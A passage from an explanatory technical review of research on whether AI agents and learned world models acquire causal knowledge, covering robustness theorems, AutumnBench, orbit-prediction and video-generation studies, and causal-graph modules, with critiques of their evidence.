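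$$P(\text{ice}\mid do(\text{frost}))=\frac{0.5}{0.625}=0.8$$

without ever looking at a road. By choosing other mixtures, the observer can work backwards from the utility to its causes, and then to their causes.

If the agent isn't optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. An agent allowed to lose up to 0.05 per bet could switch anywhere between $q=0.594$ and $q=0.656$, which puts the estimate between 0.76 and 0.84. Doubling the allowed loss roughly doubles the error. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows in proportion to the loss when the loss is small, although weak causal links may disappear from the reconstructed diagram. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with small losses.

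The theorem requires an agent to be robust to all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, which passing a finite test can't establish. Success in 40 mazes with unseen wall layouts is evidence of robustness to changes in the walls, but not in mass or friction. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still implies some causal knowledge, though less complete. The theorem also doesn't cover some shifts because they are hard to express as interventions, such as the appearance of a new variable.

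The first assumption excludes most of the agents discussed so far. A robot that pushes a block changes the environment to earn its reward, whereas the betting agent leaves the road as it was. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

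The LessWrong forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls this assumption "pretty major" and raises two further objections, one of which is that the agent is told which intervention has taken place, whereas a real agent has to find out through its senses. One of the paper's authors replied there that coping with an unknown change is strictly harder, so any agent that manages it must have the same knowledge. The reply is sound, but it also means real agents are less likely to satisfy the condition.

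The other objection is that the theorem is about the agent's behaviour, not its internals. The observer chooses the variables, so the same agent could yield one causal diagram in terms of blood pressure and sodium and another in terms of diet and life expectancy. The agent may not consult anything corresponding to either diagram when it decides. The theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to answer causal questions, which is weaker than what people often mean by having a world model.

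### What an agent must know to reach every goal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goals instead of the environment. The agent may now affect its environment. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. A goal of depth $n$ is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

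Under these assumptions, an observer can recover an estimate $\hat P$ of any transition probability $P$ from the agent's choices, with

$$\lvert\hat P-P\rvert\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The method again relies on finding where a choice switches. Suppose a sticky door opens on 60% of attempts. We ask a robot to try it 100 times, and its first move must commit it to either at most $k$ openings or more than $k$. A robot trying to succeed picks "more than $k$" up to $k=59$ and "at most $k$" from $k=60$, so its first moves reveal a probability of about 60%.

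With a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is 0.07 for a transition with probability 0.5. For a transition with probability 0.01, it is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore treat a rare event as impossible and still be as capable as the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step (a depth of one) need not know the probabilities at all.

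The theorem covers new goals but not new configurations, which require different knowledge. Suppose a lamp and a door always change at the same moment. The transition probabilities are the same whether the lamp's circuit controls the door or the door's circuit controls the lamp, so an agent can reach every goal without knowing which circuit controls the other. If someone cuts the wire between them, the agent needs to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals. By that reasoning, a perfect score on AnyGoal, which changes only the goals, would be weaker evidence of causal knowledge than a perfect score under altered physics.

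It is doubtful that any real agent satisfies the condition. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if a deterministic policy without memory is suboptimal, no upper bound below 100% on its failure rate holds at every depth. For example, if a mistake in one state reduces the agent's chance of success by a relative 1% each time a goal passes through that state, the agent has 0.7% of the optimal chance after 500 passes.

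They therefore offer guarantees for single transitions, based only on goals that depend on that transition. For the depth and failure rate used above, their bound is about 0.04 instead of 0.07. However, their certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can audit an agent in a known environment but cannot discover the dynamics of an unknown one.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals, and allows it to choose actions at random. This adds an error term that is proportional to the average shortfall and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. Nayebi also states that the recovered probabilities are causal when choosing an action amounts to intervening on it. Even then, they aren't enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether steering would have worked on an occasion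 when braking failed, but a planner doesn't need those answers.

The result is weaker still when an agent sees only part of the state. Nayebi shows that doing well then no longer implies that the agent's policy reveals the true transition probabilities, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, recovers these probabilities, but only by defining goals in terms of the hidden state, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals refer to what the agent observes, it need not know the hidden world. For the driver, a goal about ice refers to the hidden state, while a goal of stopping in time refers only to what the driver observes.

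The result also requires far more goals than any benchmark tests. Cifuentes points out that the set of all goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The original proof also needs only a subset, whose size Nayebi gives as proportional to $n\lvert A\rvert\lvert S\rvert^2$. For an eight-by-eight grid with four actions and a depth of 100, that is about 1.6 million goals, while each AnyGoal score seems to be based on 150 episodes. A finite test can leave most transitions unexamined, and as Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

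In a small simulated environment, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities from agents that failed some goals completely, so the strict condition isn't always necessary. But an agent doesn't necessarily plan with the model that can be recovered from it. If the agent has a separate world model, the theorem doesn't show that the knowledge is in that network, since it may come from the policy or the value function.

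### Mechanisms with few inputs

The theorems show that success implies knowledge. In AnyGoal's Proposition 1, Nam and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, stating what a model must have learned, and from what data, to predict correctly in combinations it has never seen.

They write the next value of each factor $k$ of the state as

$$z_{k,t+1}=T_{k,r}(u_{k,t}),$$

where $u_{k,t}$ contains only the parts of the state and action that affect that factor. The regime $r$ is the current kind of interaction, such as free movement, contact or grasping. The proposition makes four assumptions.

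1. The state contains everything needed to predict the next one, and the dynamics are the same in training and testing.
2. Training has identified each mechanism $T_{k,r}$ correctly on the inputs it covered, and the model can tell which regime applies.
3. Each mechanism depends on only a few inputs.
4. In the test, the inputs to each mechanism stay within those covered in training for the same regime.

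If the learned mechanism for factor $k$ has an error of at most $\epsilon_{k,r}$ on its training inputs, the error of the whole one-step prediction is at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_k\epsilon_{k,r}^2}$$

for any test combination, including new ones. With four factors and an error of 0.01 in each, the total is at most 0.02.

In Avoid-T, for example, a pusher must move left, away from a block on its right, although experts in the training data nearly always moved towards the block. Suppose the training data do include the pusher moving left from the same spot, but with the block on its left. The full combination of pusher, block and action is still new, but the pusher's own movement depends only on its position, its speed and the action, and training covered those together. A model that has learned this mechanism can predict the pusher's movement correctly without using the block's position.

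The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which fails for a model that predicts the pusher's movement from the expert's habits instead of from the action. Nam and colleagues present the result as one sufficient condition, not as a claim that expert data reveal the mechanisms. The ice in the driver example violates the first assumption because it is missing from the state and the success rate of braking depends on who decides to brake.

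Contact makes the other assumptions harder to meet. In free movement, the pusher's displacement may depend on little more than the action, so 16 directions of movement need about 16 kinds of example. When the pusher touches the block, the block's motion also depends on the contact point and the block's angle. With 40 contact points and 36 angles, there are $16\times40\times36=23{,}040$ cases. A model built to treat rotated copies of a scene as the same case would need only 640, but an ordinary network has to learn this equivalence from data.

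Expert data also cover few contact points, since experts touch the block mainly where a push moves it toward the goal. Pushing it away from the goal, as in Antigoal, may require contact points that rarely occur in training. In that case the local inputs are also new, and the fourth assumption fails.

Finally, a tiny error in position can put the model in the wrong regime. If a gripper misses a cube by a millimetre but the model predicts contact, the model applies the grasping mechanism and predicts that the cube rises, when it actually stays on the table. The bound assumes that the regime is correct, so it doesn't cover this mistake, even if the model has learned both grasping and free movement perfectly.

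## Tests of whether trained models hold causal structure

A wrong mechanism can fit all the recorded data, as the rule with a fixed wall does in the grid example. To detect it, a researcher has to find a situation where the wrong and right mechanisms lead to different predictions.

### Free exploration, then a changed environment

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-phase protocol called WorldTest. The agent first explores an environment without any reward or goal, and can reset it to its starting state at any time. It then enters a challenge derived from that environment, with an explicit objective. The agent knows what type of challenge to expect, but not the details. The score depends only on its behaviour in the challenge, so the protocol works for people and for any kind of model.

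AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including arcade-style games, simulated plant growth and the strategy game Nim. Random events affect the dynamics in 17 of them. Each world has three challenges, for a total of 129 problems.

- **Masked-frame prediction.** The agent watches a partly hidden recording and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection.** One of the world's rules changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to report when. It gets full marks for the exact time step, partial credit for a late answer and nothing for an answer before the change.
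- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement, without being able to reset.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language-based reasoning models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The models read the grid as lists of colour names and, with their weights fixed, worked out the rules from a record of their own moves. None of them is a dynamics network trained on trajectories, so the results are not direct evidence about agents such as Dreamer or LeWorldModel.

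The human score was close to the maximum and higher than every model's in all three types of challenge, while the models often failed. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the scores were calculated differently. Each model attempted each problem once. Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of their scores because some participants made little effort. On a problem scored 0 or 1, the human score is therefore 1 if about five of the 20 people succeed. A model with a 25% chance of solving each problem would average 0.25 with one attempt per problem, but about 0.6 if it made 20 attempts at each and was scored the way the humans were.

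During exploration, people reset every world at least once, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter does when changing one thing at a time. The overlap between their actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people use resets to test hypotheses, but note that this is only an association. They also found that models often kept to a rule they had inferred during exploration even after the challenge contradicted it.

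The five models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the gap may have narrowed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines the recorded runs of two newer models on a related set of interactive games. Among other things, these games test whether a model applies what it learned in one level to the next.

### Accurate orbits and false forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained and tested their own 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from past positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in solar systems that were not in its training data.

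The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, in which a sun of mass $m_1$ attracts a planet of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ with a force

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

If the network's predictions are based on something like this law, it should learn to output the force from a few labelled examples. Vafa and colleagues continued its training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

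They then trained the model to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five samples. The search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not include distance. The same search recovered the correct law in every sample when applied to the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

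This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the network, because the comparison model was given $m_2$. Positions alone hardly reveal $m_2$, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. But missing masses cannot explain the whole failure. A network that applied the law with guessed masses would still predict a force proportional to the inverse square of the distance, and none of the five formulas has that form. The differences between the formulas are weaker evidence. If the predictions follow no simple law, the search will fit the noise in each sample, so the differences do not show that the network learned five separate laws.

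Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on an agent that moves along a line of five positions. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead from the first position to the second. The researchers assigned each position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled sequences, and checked whether it gave the same label to new sequences that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.48 and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored 0.78. Both networks' top predictions for the next move were still always legal.

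In the board game Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 after training on 20 million games and 0.71 without that training. One reason may be that the networks needed to know only which moves were legal. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later in the game, so tracking only legal moves is less reliable over a long rollout than for one step.

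### A shorter memory and a different mechanism

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear readout of the trained vectors recovered the true coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Without accurate positions, a network cannot accurately calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

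Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which made the network more robust to its own errors in long rollouts. With well-chosen noise, it predicted better than the best binned network at every dataset size they tried. A network given 100 past positions still represented the shape of the orbit better than the force, but limiting it to two positions reversed this.

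| Past positions | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the orbit's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Long memory lets a network fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, as Johannes Kepler's description of the orbits would suggest. With two positions, there are too few points to fit an ellipse without further knowledge. What the network can do is approximate Newton's law over a short time step $\Delta t$:

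$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert^3}.$$

Suppose that $GM=1$, $\Delta t=0.2$ and a planet on a circular orbit has just reached $(1,0)$. If it continued in a straight line, its next position would be about $(1.020,0.199)$. The last term pulls it back to $(0.980,0.199)$, which matches the true position to three decimal places. A network with such a short memory can hardly be accurate without computing this pull.

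The network with the longer memory made more accurate long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one that represents the force less accurately.

These results explain why force was missing, but they come from an easier problem. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time, used a single time step and gave every sun the same mass. If the mass varied, two positions would not be enough to determine it, just as one push is not enough to determine a block's mass when the friction is also unknown. Their readouts show that a network contains information about force, but not that it uses this information. The method also requires researchers to know which quantity to look for.

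### A rule or the nearest training case

Before these studies, Kang, Yue and colleagues tested whether video generators apply physical rules or copy similar training cases (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024). They trained diffusion models on simulated videos of simple shapes that move, collide or fall. Each model received the first few frames and generated the rest. The videos included no actions, so the tests concern physical prediction, not control by an agent.

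For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 on new videos within the training range. The measuring method alone had an error of 0.010. The model's error rose to 0.427 for balls with sizes or speeds outside the training range. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside that range, which for a smaller model was 0.433 after 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

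To test for copying, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on balls moving right at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0, then showed it slower balls, which it tended to speed up. After they added mirrored videos to the training data, slow balls sometimes reversed direction once the given frames had ended. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model treated the mirrored videos as the closest match, but they are not the closest by velocity alone. For a ball moving right at 1.0, a training velocity of 2.5 to the right differs by 1.5, while 2.5 to the left differs by 3.5. The model must have compared the videos in some other way, but it had clearly not learned that an undisturbed ball keeps its velocity.

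A test with colours gives clearer evidence of copying. When trained only on videos of red balls and blue squares, the model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. In similar comparisons, colour took priority over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape.

The models did better at combining familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes in which four of eight object types interact, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and asked people to mark videos that looked physically wrong.

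| Combinations in training | Marked wrong, familiar combinations | Marked wrong, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the amount of data. Their results outside the training range make this plausible, but the table does not prove it. Every combination contributed 100,000 videos, so the training set with 60 combinations was also ten times as large as the one with six.

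These models were small and trained only on simple shapes, so their error rates can't be used to predict those of current video generators. The test is still useful because its training cases are chosen so that a model that copies them produces a visibly different video from one that follows the rule.

### Adding a causal graph to a world model

If ordinary training does not reliably produce the right mechanisms, one remedy is to build causal structure into the network. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets a sensible standard for such designs, which is that the case for explicit structure is overstated if an ordinary predictor with the same computing budget does equally well on unfamiliar interventions.

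In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) add a module between a world model's encoder and its transition model. The module learns a causal graph of the latent factors, with a penalty that discourages loops. During training, it also receives the simulator's true state when available.

To test the result, Ding and colleagues take a recorded scene, change one variable such as an object's position, and run the simulator again. The model has to rank the resulting image above other candidates, including one that shows the outcome without the change. They compared eight world models with and without the module. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which the correct image ranked first, and the number of models whose score rose or fell.

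| Environment | Without module | With module | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4 | 23.7 | 7 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 25.0 | 28.3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2D shapes | 45.3 | 48.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3D cubes | 25.8 | 26.9 | 5 | 3 |

The gain under gravity is large in relative terms, but even the 41% that two models reached is a modest score. The ranks Ding and colleagues report suggest that the correct image usually came first or second, and that the other image in the top two was probably the unchanged outcome. If so, choosing between those two at random would score about 50%.

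The module could also damage ordinary prediction. In Chemistry, one model's accuracy ten steps ahead fell from 78% to 25%.

Most of the gain under gravity may come from the training procedure rather than the graph. Ding and colleagues train the world model first, then the causal module, and then the transition model again. For one world model, the full procedure raised the score from 11.5% to 31.0%, but the score still reached 27.7% with the causal module bypassed. The 3.3-point difference could be due to chance, because the scores appear to be based on only a few hundred questions. In their main comparison, the same world model with the module scored only 15.0%, so training settings made more difference than the graph did.

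### 1,240 runs and a model without a graph

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) examined whether better causal graphs lead to better predictions. The experiments use three simulated tasks in which several agents have to coordinate, for example by opening two doors in the right order. Ghosh randomized the experts' actions with probability $\sigma$, which weakens the link between the agents' hidden intentions and what happens next. An algorithm then estimated a causal graph from the recordings. Five types of world model used the graph to weight their inputs, while a sixth did not receive it.

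The analysis pools 1,240 training runs and compares two measures. Graph error is the distance between the estimated graph and the true one. Prediction error is the error in the predicted next state when the agents follow an adversarial policy, which behaves very differently from the experts. Lower is better for both, so we would expect a positive correlation if better graphs produced better predictions.

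The correlation across all runs was negative because the tasks differ greatly in size and typical error. Ghosh therefore calculated it within groups of comparable runs and found +0.59. On its own, the positive correlation looks like good evidence that accurate causal knowledge makes a world model robust.

However, the correlation was +0.69 for the model that never received a graph. Since a graph could not have improved that model's predictions, something else must have improved both them and the graph estimates, and it could also explain the correlation in the other five models. The models with and without a graph did not differ significantly ($p=0.29$).

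Ghosh identifies $\sigma$ as the common cause. Recordings with more random actions led to lower graph error (a correlation of −0.75) and lower prediction error (−0.48). With $\sigma$ held fixed, the correlation between the two errors fell from +0.59 to −0.01.

This explanation conflicts with the description of the groups. Each group is supposed to contain only runs with the same $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ cannot produce a correlation within it. The amount of data is another possible cause, because Ghosh used two dataset sizes and more data should improve both the graph and the predictions. The control is convincing whichever cause is right, because it relies only on the sixth model having no graph.

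In direct comparisons on familiar layouts, three of the designs with a causal graph did no better than the model without one, and a fourth did worse. The control does not show that a causal graph is useless, however, because in the two-door task the estimated graph left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs available to the network and so hardly restricted it. Corrupting the graph also raised prediction error in every group of environments, so the networks did depend on it.

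The graph helped most when Ghosh set the door that is normally still closed to open and the other door to closed, a combination that never occurs in training. All the models predicted the doors badly, but Ghosh's main design predicted the agents' own state with an error of 0.03, compared with 2.37 for the model without a graph. The graph limited which inputs affect the agents' movement, so the unfamiliar doors didn't spoil that prediction. We would expect this benefit from mechanisms with few inputs.

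Another of Ghosh's tests is harder to interpret. It changes the rules so that an agent that steps into a wall reappears on the opposite side of the room. Every model's average error stayed about the same, which Ghosh counts as successful transfer. But the models had no information about the new rule, so one that had learned the old rule correctly should make more errors at the walls. The unchanged average more likely means that steps into walls were rare, or that the models already predicted them badly under the old rule.

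### What a pass on each test rules out

A model without the right mechanism may still pass a test by using a lookup table, copying a demonstrator's habits, matching the nearest training case or applying a wrong general rule. The accompanying table shows which of these a good score would rule out.

| Test | Lookup table | Habit | Nearest-case copy | Wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutumnBench, change detection | No | Partly | No | Partly |
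| AutumnBench, planning | No | Yes | No | No |
| Forces learned from a few labels | Yes | Not tested | Partly | Partly |
| Speeds outside the training range | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Partly |
| Next image after a changed state | Yes | Not tested | No | Partly |
| Adversarial policy, familiar layout | No | Yes | No | No |

A lookup table can detect a changed rule by registering that a stored transition no longer holds, and it can reach new goals by chaining stored transitions. Copying can succeed after a small change of state if the new state resembles one from training, and it can partly succeed on the forces if labelled points lie close together. To reveal a habit, a researcher has to vary the action from the same state, as in the tests of action sensitivity. The tests without an agent cannot do this.

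No test in the table fully excludes a wrong mechanism, since another rule might always fit the same results. A researcher can only exclude particular alternatives, by finding an intervention for which the candidate mechanisms predict different results. For the orbit networks, one such intervention would be a sudden push that makes a planet 10% faster. If the planet had been circling its sun at distance 1, Newton's law would put it at distance 1.53 half an orbit later. A network that continues the old ellipse would still predict distance 1, while one that computes the force from the last two positions should predict the new path, since the training data include orbits of that shape.

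Passing this test would not mean that the short-memory network had learned the whole law. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on the original circular orbit would escape. The network was trained with only one value for the sun's mass, so it would predict that the planet keeps circling.
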